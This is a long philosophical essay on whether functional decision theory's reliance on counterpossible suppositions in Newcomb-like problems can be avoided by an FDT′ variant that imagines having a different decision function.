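# Whether imagining an agent with a different decision procedure avoids counterpossible reasoning in Newcomb-like problems

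## Newcomb's problem and the decision theory that supposes an impossibility

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what will follow. The standard method is to calculate the expected utility of each option by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability if the agent takes the option, then adding the products. The agent then takes the option with the highest total. For most choices, nobody needs to ask what "if the agent takes the option" means. But in Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which somebody has already predicted the agent's choice, what she should do depends on the meaning of that phrase, and philosophers have argued over it for more than half a century.

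*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) presents functional decision theory (FDT) as a newer rival to the two established theories, evidential and causal decision theory. An agent who follows FDT treats her choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks what would happen if that function had one output or another. But a mathematical function has only one output for any given input, so whenever she supposes that she chooses differently than she in fact does, she supposes something mathematically impossible. One proposed repair is to let her imagine having a different function, which is surely possible. Whether this works depends on what the impossible supposition contributed to the theory.

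### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before she chooses, a predictor forecasts her choice, puts the million in the opaque box if the forecast is that she will one-box, and otherwise leaves it empty. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor has been right 99% of the time and has already gone away. The agent knows all of this.

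| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two short arguments support opposite choices. Whatever the forecast was, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, and nothing the agent does now can change the forecast, so she should take both. On the other hand, nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million and nearly everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000, so she should take one.

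Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, lists several conditions on Newcomb's problem, including that the agent plays only once, cares only about the money, and knows nothing about herself that would make the predictor's record a bad guide to her own case. Neal discusses a philosophy student who knows that the predictor asked her only whether she studies philosophy, and that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes. She can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides. For her, the 99% record no longer links choice and contents, so she isn't facing Newcomb's problem.

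### One formula, three suppositions

A single formula covers all three theories:

EU(a) = Σ P(s, supposing a) × U(a, s)

Here a is an act, s is a state of the world (the opaque box is full, or it is empty), and U(a, s) is the payoff from the table, with dollars standing in for value. The sum runs over the states. The theories differ only in how to read "supposing a". Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, set out the three readings in parallel:

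- evidential decision theory (EDT) uses P(s | a)
- causal decision theory (CDT) uses P(s | do(Act = a))
- functional decision theory uses P(s | do(FDT = a))

On the evidential reading the act is a piece of news. P(s | a) is ordinary conditional probability: how likely is a full box, on learning that the agent one-boxed? With this predictor the answer is 0.99, and on learning that she two-boxed it is 0.01. So the sums are:

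- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The evidential agent takes one box, even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Neal calculates the expected payoffs for any accuracy R, and one-boxing comes out ahead when R exceeds 0.5005.

The "do" in the causal reading comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. To evaluate do(Act = a), one takes a diagram of what causes what, sets the act to a by hand, recalculates everything downstream of the act, and leaves the rest alone. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, draws the contrast with EDT in a statistician's terms: EDT looks at the average utility among people who in fact choose a, CDT at the average there would be if an outside intervention made everyone choose a. The contents of the box are not downstream of the act, so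 their probability stays wherever it was. Call the probability of a full box p:

- one-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of p, so the causal agent takes both boxes. The predictor can follow the same reasoning, so the agent will usually find the opaque box empty.

FDT keeps Pearl's operation but applies it at a different point in the diagram. Let d be the agent's actual decision function, the mathematical function from her information to her action. (For an agent who follows FDT, the "FDT" in the formula above stands for d.) In the diagram that such an agent uses, the output of d is upstream of both her act and the forecast, because the predictor made the forecast by estimating what d would output. Setting the output to "one-box" makes her one-box and makes the opaque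 box full with probability 0.99. That probability falls to 0.01 if the output is set to "two-box", which makes her two-box. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 and $11,000, so she takes one box. Levinstein and Soares summarize the difference from CDT as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." Yudkowsky and Soares would rather have the agent choose a policy, which maps every possible observation to an action, but in Newcomb's problem she observes nothing that bears on the choice, so the two versions agree.

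One might object that the FDT agent should take the extra thousand, since she knows how she reasons and is already 99% sure that the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that to evaluate two-boxing she has to suppose that d outputs "two-box", and that in the situation she then imagines, the predictor has forecast this and the box is probably empty. She doesn't need to believe that signals travel back in time. But she rejects two-boxing because its expected payoff is $11,000, a figure calculated for a situation in which d has an output that it does not have.

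None of this settles who is right. Causal theorists commonly say that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards a choice, however the agent comes to make it. They also deny that the $1,000 argument is neutral, since it already assumes that the forecast should stay fixed when the agent imagines choosing differently. Neal notes that fifty-seven years have passed without a consensus, and defends two-boxing in every version that could be staged with present technology, where the forecast would rest on statistics about groups of people. Neal argues that a near-perfect forecast could come only from simulating the agent's thoughts, and that an agent who cannot tell whether she is the simulation may have a causal reason to one-box. To ask whether FDT needs its impossible supposition, though, one can grant FDT's verdict and examine what is needed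 to reach it.

### Lesions and calculators

EDT and FDT yield the same two figures in Newcomb's problem, but they recommend different choices in the smoking lesion problem. In that problem, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer 99% of the time, while people without the lesion get cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. If smoking is a sure sign of the lesion, EDT's expected values are the same as in Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for abstaining and $11,000 for smoking, so an agent who follows EDT abstains. Sjölander classes this as a standard case of confounding, in which a common cause produces a statistical association. The lesion causes cancer without anyone predicting what the agent will decide, so in both the CDT and FDT diagrams the chance of cancer stays the same when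 she supposes a different choice. Agents who follow either theory therefore smoke.

Even a causal agent has reason to treat the two cases differently. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering her two binding commitments. Before the predictor makes the forecast, she can commit to taking one box, and before the cancer spreads, she can commit to giving up smoking. She would gladly accept the first offer and refuse the second.

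Still, Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the lesion problem badly confused, because the agent has to be ignorant of her own desires, and Levinstein and Soares replace it with a blackmail letter. An honest and accurate predictor writes to the agent asking for $1,000, but sends the letter only if either her house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she will not. An evidential agent who receives the letter pays, because paying would prove that her house has no termites. An FDT agent refuses, because the output of her decision function does not affect whether the house has termites.

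The predictor has what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence, and the lesion lacks it. Two systems have this relation when they compute the same function, so that their outputs match for logical and not only causal reasons. Their example is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each computing 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one display can be confident that the other shows it too, because both calculators are computing the same sum. No signal passes between them, and their insides may be quite different. They need not even share a history, since one could have been built by aliens who discovered arithmetic for themselves. If two calculators both happen to be pink, their colors don't depend on each other in this way, because the second would still be pink if the owner of the first had bought a green one.

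The agent and the predictor are in much the same position as the calculators. The predictor does not need to contain a copy of d. A good model of the agent is enough, and a 99% record is about what one would expect from a calculator that occasionally malfunctions. But the forecast must be connected to d in some such way, and a good track record alone does not guarantee this. Levinstein and Soares describe a predictor who looks only at eye colour. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people two-box, and that the agent has blue eyes and knows the predictor's method. The forecast then has nothing to do with d, so an FDT agent takes both boxes.

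### Counterfactuals and counterpossibles

A counterfactual is a conditional about what would be so if something false but possible were true, such as "If she had missed the train, she would have been late." To judge this one, we consider a situation in which she misses the train and little else is different. CDT began with conditionals of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter to David Lewis that the expected-utility formula should use the probability of a conditional such as "if I were to take just one box, the forecast would have been one-boxing". Even an agent who in fact takes both boxes can suppose this without trouble, because there is a coherent situation in which she takes only one.

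A counterpossible is a conditional whose "if" part could not be true, such as "If 6288 + 1048 were 3159, the till would be short." No coherent situation fits the "if" part, so on Stalnaker's analysis every such conditional is true, whatever follows the "then".

Yudkowsky and Soares compare CDT's way of imagining a different act to imagining a broken calculator that shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048. The agent's hand does something new while the output of its decision procedure d stays the same. They mean this as a criticism, and perhaps it is a good one, but a broken calculator is at least possible. The FDT agent's supposition is like imagining that the calculator works perfectly and 6288 + 1048 has a different sum, which is impossible.

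The sum obviously could not come to something else. It is less obvious that d could not have a different output, and everything else depends on this claim. Kocurek argues for it in a few lines of *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. A longer version of the argument is as follows. Suppose that the agent in fact one-boxes, and let x be the information she has when she chooses.

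1. A function, in the mathematical sense, is a fixed pairing of inputs with outputs. Among its other pairs, d pairs x with "one-box".
2. There is nothing more to the identity of a function than its pairs. Take d, change the output for x to "two-box", leave every other pair alone, and the result is another function. Call it e.
3. So if the agent's decision function outputs "two-box" on x in some situation, then in that situation she has e, or some other function that is not d.
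4. Which output d pairs with x does not vary from one situation to another, any more than the sum of 6288 and 1048 does. Since d outputs "one-box" on x, it does so in every possible situation.
5. "d outputs two-box on x" is therefore true in no possible situation. It is impossible, and a conditional that starts from it is a counterpossible.

The agent could have done otherwise, as intuition suggests. Her source code, the program that computes her decision function, might have been different, though not every change would matter, because different programs can compute the same function. A cosmic ray might have made her hand go to both boxes even though d output "one-box". She might have had some other information y, and d may well output "two-box" on y. All of these are possible, but d does not output "two-box" on x in any of them.

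The agent's uncertainty also doesn't make a different output of d possible. Until she finishes deliberating, she doesn't know what d outputs, much as someone who hasn't done the sum may wonder whether it comes to 7326, but in both cases the wrong answer is still impossible. The predictor's occasional errors don't help either, because they allow the forecast to differ from d's output without changing that output.

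Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT is in a similar position. If the world is deterministic, a CDT agent can also take only one action, and she too weighs her options by imagining herself doing things she will not do. This seems a fair answer to the charge that FDT agents are under the delusion that they control mathematics, but it does less to resolve the difficulty about supposing an impossibility. Given the actual past and the laws of nature, a deterministic agent who one-boxed could not have taken both boxes. She would have taken both if the past had been slightly different, and that past is coherent, whereas no change to the past would make 6288 + 1048 equal 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. The $11,000 for two-boxing came from a diagram with an arrow from d's output to the forecast,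 and nobody yet has a general method for determining which arrows such a diagram should contain.

Kocurek notices, however, that the five-step argument relies on reading "my decision function" as a fixed name for d. The phrase can also describe whatever function the agent has in the situation she is imagining. On that reading, "my decision function outputs two-box" is true in many possible situations, since in some of them she has e. Yudkowsky and Soares considered and rejected a variant of their theory along these lines, which they called FDT′, but it has a clear appeal. An agent who wants to know how two-boxing would turn out cannot coherently suppose that d outputs "two-box", so it would help if she could suppose instead that she had a different function and still arrive at $11,000.

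## Why it is hard to suppose a mathematical falsehood

An agent can suppose that she has some function other than d using only ordinary counterfactual reasoning, which philosophers have studied closely since the 1960s. But she needs something more to suppose that d outputs "two-box" when it actually outputs "one-box", because on the standard account of counterfactuals every conclusion about that impossible case is true. If she could avoid that supposition, she would escape this problem and a related one about probabilities, though she would still have to decide what else to change in the situation she imagines.

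### When no possible situation fits

The standard account uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) sets out the version associated with Stalnaker and Lewis, which ranks worlds by their similarity to the actual one. Let w be the actual world and p any proposition. A selection function f picks out f(w, p), the set of worlds most like w in which p is true. Then:

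"If p were so, q would be so" is true at w when q is true in every world in f(w, p).

The conditional about the missed train, for instance, is true if she is late in all the worlds that f picks out.

Now let p be "d outputs two-box on x", where d in fact outputs "one-box" on x. This p is true in no possible world, so f(w, p) is empty. It follows that q is true in every world in the set, whatever q may be, just as a teacher with no pupils can truthfully claim that all her pupils speak Greek. Philosophers call such conditionals trivially or vacuously true. In Newcomb's problem, both of these are trivially true:

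- If d output "two-box", the opaque box would be empty.
- If d output "two-box", the opaque box would be full.

The FDT agent rejected two-boxing because she accepted the first of these and not the second. If she has to accept both, her expected-utility calculation breaks down. Suppose that P(s, supposing a) is the probability that s would be the case if d output a. An agent who knows that d outputs "one-box" gives both conditionals probability 1, so her sum for two-boxing is:

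1 × $1,001,000 + 1 × $1,000 = $1,002,000

That is $1,000 more than the two boxes could hold. She could raise the figure further by adding a state in which the opaque box holds a billion dollars, since that state would also get probability 1. For one-boxing, her supposition is true and the sum is the usual $990,000, so two-boxing looks better. If d instead outputs "two-box", one-boxing is the impossible option and its sum is $1,000,000, against $11,000 for two-boxing, so in both cases the act that d does not output looks better.

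One might object that nobody treats conditionals this way in conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that even if John F. Kennedy couldn't have passed universal healthcare, it doesn't seem to follow that if he had, he would have granted insects coverage. The example counts against an older "strict" account, on which "if p, then q" is true if q is true in every relevant world where p is true. If no relevant world contains a universal healthcare law, the remark about insects is trivially true. Warmbrōd, who defends a strict account, replies that listeners interpret a speaker charitably and widen the range of relevant worlds until it includes some in which the "if" part is true. This seems reasonable for the Kennedy example, but Warmbrōd's rule covers only "if" parts that are themselves consistent. The agent will not find a world in which d outputs "two-box" on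 x, however far she widens the range. Kocurek lists several rival accounts that allow some counterpossibles to be false, but using one of them means giving up the standard account.

### A million dollars in an empty box

Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) gives a version of the problem that does not mention possible worlds. Schwarz, a philosopher, had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, and he published his main complaints in this piece. He worried that the paper said so little about what probabilities an agent should have under an impossible supposition.

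Mathematicians make impossible suppositions, most often in proofs by contradiction. To prove that there is no largest prime number, they suppose that there is one, multiply all the primes together and add 1. The result would be a prime larger than the largest prime, which is a contradiction. At each step, the mathematician accepts "if A were so, B would be so" because B follows mathematically from A.

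The trouble is that everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, a result that logicians call explosion. The calculator example shows how quickly it happens:

1. Suppose that 6288 + 1048 = 3159.
2. The sum is also 7336, so 3159 = 7336.
3. Subtract 3159 from both sides: 0 = 4177.
4. Divide by 4177: 0 = 1.
5. Multiply by a million: 0 = 1,000,000.

Anyone can prove that d outputs "one-box" on x by working through the calculation, so supposing that it outputs "two-box" produces a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction. If d output "two-box", the opaque box would therefore be empty, contain a million dollars, and contain a round square. Schwarz concludes that "FDT is doomed" if supposition works this way.

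Perhaps supposing a falsehood doesn't have to work as it does in a proof by contradiction, where the mathematician uses any theorem that helps to reach the contradiction. The FDT agent only wants to know what is in the box, so she could stop drawing consequences before she reaches a contradiction. In effect she already does this when she follows the arrows in her diagram of Newcomb's problem without asking what else would follow in arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the hypothetical situations an agent constructs to notes on scratch paper, and deny that these situations need to be possible worlds.

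That prevents the explosion, but the agent can then no longer use mathematics to decide which consequences to draw. "The box is empty" and "the box is full" both follow from her supposition, and she needs some other reason to write down only one. The arrow from d's output to the forecast records her choice but does not justify it.

### Whose "not"?

Even if the agent does stop in time, Schwarz doubts that the numbers she is left with are still probabilities. If one statement logically entails another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. While the agent supposes that d outputs "two-box", she presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, including the Peano axioms, the usual starting points for proofs about whole numbers. If she were no longer sure whether 0 = 1, Schwarz remarks, "all bets are off". But these elementary facts entail that d outputs "one-box", so she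 violates the rule by being certain of the premises and certain that the conclusion is false.

The difficulty of supposing a mathematical falsehood affects the foundations of FDT as well as the calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares use a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which shows that an agent whose preferences and judgments of likelihood satisfy certain conditions will maximize expected utility. Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes an agent's probabilities are still coherent after she supposes something.

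Kocurek answers the charge of incoherence by way of a small example. Write P(B ‖ A) for the probability of B on the supposition that A, and let the agent suppose an outright contradiction, A ∧ ¬A ("A and not A"). The problem then takes three steps:

1. Whatever she supposes is certain under that supposition, so P(A ∧ ¬A ‖ A ∧ ¬A) = 1.
2. "A and B" is never more probable than A alone or B alone. So, under the supposition, A has probability 1 and ¬A has probability 1.
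3. The probability of "not A" is always 1 minus the probability of A. So ¬A has probability 0.

Kocurek argues that "not" changes its meaning partway through the argument. The agent uses one "not" in her own thinking, and the theorist who describes her probabilities uses another. The laws of probability are stated in the theorist's language. We already need this distinction to describe people who use an unusual logic. For example, an intuitionistic logician does not accept that "A or not A" holds for every A, and may be less than certain of it in some cases. A theorist who uses ordinary logic can describe this logician without abandoning ordinary probability theory, as long as he does not confuse the logician's "or" and "not" with the ordinary ones.

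Kocurek therefore uses two sets of symbols, ¬ and ∧ for the agent and − and ∩ for the theorist. In any situation, −A is true exactly when A is not true. But ¬A is simply another sentence in the agent's language, and in an impossible situation it can be true alongside A. If we assume that her "and" works normally, the probabilities under the supposition are:

| Sentence | Whose symbols | Probability |
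|---|---|---|
| A | shared | 1 |
| ¬A | the agent's | 1 |
| A ∧ ¬A | the agent's | 1 |
| −A | the theorist's | 0 |
| A ∩ −A | the theorist's | 0 |

The law in step 3 applies to −A, whose probability is 1 − 1 = 0, and not to ¬A, so the contradiction disappears. The same treatment should work for arithmetic. The theorist can describe a situation in which the agent's sentences for the Peano axioms and her sentence "d outputs two-box" are all true, because the theorist's own logic allows those sentences to be true together.

 

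This seems a good answer to the charge of incoherence. The probabilities of a full box and an empty box can now add up to 1, and the absurd total of $1,002,000 no longer arises. But they would add up to 1 whether the full box had probability 0.01 or 0.99, and Kocurek's distinction gives the agent no reason to choose 0.01. Kocurek suggests that the agent can look for an answer by reinterpreting the terms in her supposition, but concedes that the reasonable reinterpretations depend on context.

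### What else would be different

Schwarz also asks what the agent should hold fixed when supposing that d outputs two-box on x. Philosophers understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event had gone differently at a particular time. But this proposition is not about any particular time or place, and Schwarz knows of no good model for supposing such general propositions, even those that could be true.

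When an agent supposes that d gives a different output in one decision problem, it is unclear whether d's output in a second, unrelated problem stays the same. If it changes, she may choose an act in the first problem because of the advantages of a different act in the second. For example, she may prefer coffee to tea, but have to suppose that d two-boxes in Newcomb's problem when she supposes that it outputs "coffee". Coffee then appears to cost her nearly a million dollars, so she orders tea.

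The outputs of d are not arbitrary, so the obvious remedy of changing one and leaving the others alone is incomplete. An FDT agent one-boxes because $990,000 is more than $11,000. Supposing that d outputs "two-box" for x does not settle whether the comparison would have come out differently, she would care less about money, or d would make a single exception for x.

*Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an essay on a personal website, lists five ways to understand a world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The formula may be literally false, in which case subtraction shows that no number equals itself. Addition may have an exception for this pair of numbers, the plus sign may stand for another operation, or the numeral 1048 may name a different number. Or people may write the left side of an equation in base 10 and the right side in base 16. The essay then proposes a way to avoid choosing between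 the corresponding readings of "d outputs two-box". If d in fact outputs "one-box", everything is provable in a world where it outputs "two-box", so an agent who could detect such "contaminated" worlds could discard them and take the only act left. The essay calls this proposal speculative, partly because FDT has no axiomatic formal system yet, and partly because failing to find a proof that a system is consistent does not show that it is inconsistent.

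A more basic problem is that the agent can no longer make the comparison that FDT requires. To find the best output, she must compare $990,000 with $11,000, but she has discarded the world to which the second figure applies. She also can't define d as the function that outputs whichever act remains. The act that d outputs always remains, so a d that two-boxes fits that definition as well as a d that one-boxes.

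Schwarz wonders why the agent shouldn't suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes, which is at least possible. This supposition would avoid explosion and the need for a special logic. But it would not by itself tell her what to hold fixed, because many agents take both boxes, and they differ in what they do elsewhere.

### Reasoning about unproved conjectures

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They observe that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", even though either this claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. The conjecture, which is still open, is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, as 11 and 13 do. Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that some gap of at most 70 million recurs infinitely often, and Han (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, reports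 that the bound has come down to 186. But to pick out only primes, even for pairs, sieve methods would need information that Lewulis (2026), in *Clusters of primes revisited*, describes as "well beyond our reach".

So the example still illustrates uncertainty, but being unsure whether a claim is true is different from supposing a claim that one knows to be false. The Riemann hypothesis, another conjecture about primes, recently moved from the first category to the second. Until November 2026, mathematicians could seriously consider what would follow if it were false. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge then announced a proof produced with the AI system Claude. Anyone who now supposes that the hypothesis is false has to decide which other parts of mathematics to give up, and the earlier uncertainty does not help with that choice.

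The comparison is fair for an FDT agent who is still deliberating, since that agent is more like the mathematician before the proof. But it doesn't help an agent who already knows that d outputs "one-box" and wants to check whether two-boxing would have been worse.

Even during deliberation, uncertainty supports a different kind of conditional from the one FDT needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two sentences. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is about what to believe on learning that Oswald was innocent. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is about how events would have gone, and it may be false when the first sentence is true. FDT needs the second kind of conditional, but a mathematician who wonders what follows if the twin prime conjecture is false is using the first kind.

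Yudkowsky and Soares themselves insist on this difference when they criticize EDT. Suppose an agent can take either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. On learning that she took the $1, one might infer that she had a good reason, perhaps that a strange man nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would simply have been poorer. Now suppose an agent treats "d outputs two-box" as an open mathematical question and asks how likely the box is to be full if she learns that the statement is true. She will get 0.01, and hence $11,000. FDT is supposed to give that figure, but she has reached it by EDT's method, conditioning on the output of d instead of on the act. The same method might lead her to take the $1 bill in the first example.

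Yudkowsky and Soares also reply, more modestly, that an FDT agent does not need a general theory of impossible suppositions. She only needs to answer questions such as how a predictor's forecast would change if her decision function had a different output. People seem to manage this when they notice that someone is predicting them and consider what their choices imply about the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence that reasonable heuristics exist.

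People seem able to reason about predictors, but they may not do so by supposing something impossible. As Kocurek points out, most people have no introspective access to the procedure by which they decide, so they can hardly hold one particular function in mind and imagine it with a different output. Someone who thinks "if I were the sort of person who takes both boxes, the predictor would have noticed" may only be imagining a different sort of person.

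## The variant that imagines using a different decision function, and the objection to it

Yudkowsky and Soares turn this habit of imagining a different sort of person into a decision theory, FDT′, which they then reject. An FDT′ agent asks what would happen if she made her decisions with a different function. Yudkowsky and Soares object that switching functions would gain her nothing, because the predictor in Newcomb's problem has predicted the function she actually has.

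### How an FDT′ agent decides

An FDT′ agent starts with a set of decision functions, F, whose members are f₁, f₂ and so on. When she has to make a decision with information x, she does the following:

1. Take a function fₙ from F.
2. Suppose that she has fₙ instead of d, and work out her expected payoff.
3. Do the same for every other function in F, and call the best one f*.
4. Do whatever f* outputs on x.

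In the notation of the earlier formula, she gives each function the value

V(fₙ) = Σ P(s, supposing she has fₙ) × U(fₙ(x), s)

and d(x) = f*(x), where f* is the function in F with the highest V.

Everything in step 2 is possible so far, since the agent could have had other habits of thought, just as she could have grown up in another country.

In the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent already considers whole policies, which are maps of the same kind as fₙ. FDT′ mainly changes what she supposes about each candidate. The FDT agent supposes that d itself yields the policy, while the FDT′ agent supposes that she has some other function that yields it.

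In step 4, the agent can't exchange d for f*, so she "emulates" f*, which means that she copies its output while still having d. This is usually enough, but Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case where it isn't. Their predictor rewards exactly those agents who follow the rule of picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and punishes everyone else. An FDT′ agent with this rule in F would find that it earned the most and would pick the first option too, but the predictor would punish her because she would still be choosing by searching through F. This difficulty doesn't arise in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor responds only to the forecast choice.

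Yudkowsky and Soares specify that d, which does the searching, is not in F. They don't say why, but the reason is probably that the search would otherwise never end. To evaluate a function in F, the agent has to find out what it outputs on x. If d were in F, she would have to find out what d outputs on x, but d starts by searching F, where it would reach d again. She loses nothing by leaving d out as long as F contains at least one function for every act open to her, because one of those functions will then output the same act d would have.

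However, d takes all its outputs from members of F. If f₁ came out best on every possible input, d would always copy f₁, so it would be the same function and belong to F. So d is outside F only if no single member matches it on every input, which is a mild condition. An agent who wants to take one box when the predictor has modelled her reasoning, and both boxes when the predictor has looked only at her eye colour, can't do it by copying a function that always one-boxes or one that always two-boxes.

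One could also take Yudkowsky and Soares to mean source code, since strictly speaking programs rather than functions search lists. A program that searches F differs from every program it examines, even if their outputs always agree. Kocurek represents decision algorithms as mathematical functions, but allows that some purposes require a finer notion, on which different algorithms can share all their inputs and outputs. The objection to FDT′ applies equally to both readings, because it concerns only what d outputs on x.

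### Replacing the agent and nothing else

Let F contain just two functions: f₁, which outputs "one-box" on x, and f₂, which outputs "two-box" on x. (Many functions output "one-box" on x, and which of them the agent should imagine is a separate problem.) Step 2 requires the agent to suppose that she has f₁ or f₂ instead of d, but it does not specify what else she should change.

The simplest answer is to change nothing else. The predictor studied an agent with d, made a forecast about d, and left. Let q be the probability that the opaque box is full as a result. Then V(f₁) is $1,000,000q and V(f₂) is $1,000,000q + $1,000, which is more whatever q may be:

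| Probability q that the box is full | V(f₁) | V(f₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

So the agent copies f₂ and takes both boxes. A predictor who has modelled d can predict this, so the bottom row is accurate. Her estimate of $11,000 for f₂ is then right, since two-boxers average that much. But her estimate of $10,000 for f₁ looks badly wrong from the standpoint of FDT, because agents who really have f₁ and face the same predictor average $990,000. She got the lower figure by imagining f₁ in front of a box that the predictor had filled or left empty based on a prediction about a different agent.

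These are the same calculations that a causal agent does, with q in place of p. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the two agents still imagine different things, because on their account the causal agent imagines changing her act but not her decision function. Schwarz disagrees, arguing that when we ask what would happen if someone took one box, we naturally imagine that her decision function outputs one-boxing, which involves no impossibility. If he is right, a causal agent already imagines a different function, and FDT′ without any change to the forecast is a roundabout description of CDT.

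It also has the feature of CDT that Yudkowsky and Soares find most objectionable. They imagine asking a causal agent, who has just two-boxed against a perfect predictor, what would have happened if she had taken one box. She replies that she would have left with nothing, which describes a situation in which a predictor she knows to be perfect made a mistake. An FDT′ agent who replaces only herself would give the same reply.

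In some problems this way of imagining things leaves her without a stable choice. In Death in Damascus, a dilemma that Yudkowsky and Soares adapt from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Death keeps an appointment book based on perfect predictions and will be waiting tomorrow in whichever city the book lists. The agent can stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and she values survival at $1,000,000. Suppose she expects d to output "stay". She then believes that the book lists Damascus. When she imagines having a function that outputs "flee", she leaves the book alone, so she imagines surviving in Aleppo:

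- staying: $0
- fleeing: $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $999,000

She should therefore flee. But if she expects d to output "flee", she believes that the book lists Aleppo, so staying is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing −$1,000. Whichever output she expects, she has a reason to do the opposite, and causal agents face the same loop.

### Changing the forecast as well

Yudkowsky and Soares repair FDT′ by requiring the agent, when she imagines having fₙ, to suppose also that everyone who predicts d does so "as if d behaved like" fₙ. When she considers f₁, she then imagines that the forecast was very probably one-boxing, and when she considers f₂, that it was very probably two-boxing. Her calculations are now the same as the FDT agent's, so V(f₁) is $990,000 and V(f₂) is $11,000.

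She copies f₁ and takes one box. In Death in Damascus, the same repair means that the book lists whichever city she imagines choosing. Staying is then worth $0 and fleeing −$1,000, so she stays and dies. FDT agrees with this variant in both problems.

The $990,000 figure is unproblematic because d does output "one-box" on x, so a predictor who predicts as if d behaved like f₁ predicts correctly. To get the $11,000, however, the agent has to imagine a predictor who examined d and very probably forecast two-boxing. Suppose the predictor works through d on paper. The predictor writes that an agent with d will compare $990,000 with $11,000 and copy the function with the larger figure, and concludes "one-box". The predictor could conclude "two-box" only by making a mistake or if 11,000 were larger than 990,000.

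This predictor is wrong 1% of the time, so there is a coherent situation in which the agent has f₂, the predictor misjudges d, and the box is empty. But supposing that she has f₂ gives her no reason to think that a mistake about d has become likely. The probability of a mistake would stay at 0.01, the box would be full with probability 0.99, and the values would be those in the top row of the table, where f₂ wins. She needs a predictor who examines d competently and still forecasts two-boxing 99% of the time, and that requires d to output "two-box".

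In Newcomb's problem, the agent can easily write in the forecast she wants without asking how the predictor arrived at it, because the problem's description tells her who the predictor is and how often the forecasts are right. Elsewhere she would have to work out which things are predictors of d and how each would respond if d behaved like fₙ, and some of them may have only a rough model of d. *Functional Decision Theory* has no general method for this. Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked an operation that takes any mathematical sentence, true or false, and returns the probabilities that would hold if it were true, but they say it isn't clear how to define one. Instead, they give the FDT agent a ready-made diagram of what depends on d's output. A repaired FDT′ agent would need the same diagram. It is still disputed whether agents can do without such a method. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors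 as game theory*, a 2026 essay, proposes an agent who ignores impossible suppositions and looks for processes that she can show to match her own.

The repair makes it unnecessary to replace d with fₙ. The repaired agent supposes that she has f₂, and she also reasons about the predictor as if d output "two-box". If d did output "two-box", an agent who had kept d would take both boxes too. So the repaired agent could drop the supposition that she has f₂, keep the one about d, and get the same $11,000. She would then be following FDT. This seems to be what Yudkowsky and Soares mean when they write that the repair puts them "right back to where we started".

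### The objection as an argument

Yudkowsky and Soares compress all this into two sentences. Spelled out, their argument seems to be:

1. To evaluate fₙ, an FDT′ agent imagines a situation in which she has fₙ instead of d.
2. In that situation, the forecast must match fₙ's output on x about as reliably as the predictor's record would suggest.
3. In that situation, the forecast is still a prediction of d.
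4. A competent prediction of d reliably matches fₙ's output on x only if d has that output.
5. At least one function in F has an output on x that differs from d's.
6. In every possible situation, d has the output on x that it actually has.
7. So, to evaluate at least one function in F, an FDT′ agent must suppose something impossible.

If this is right, FDT′ has no advantage over FDT.

Most of the premises are hard to deny. The first only restates the definition of FDT′. If every function in F had the same output as d, the agent would have nothing to choose between, so at least one must differ. Because d is a mathematical function, it cannot vary from one possible situation to another. The premise about competent predictions rules out lucky mistakes, which the agent has no reason to expect.

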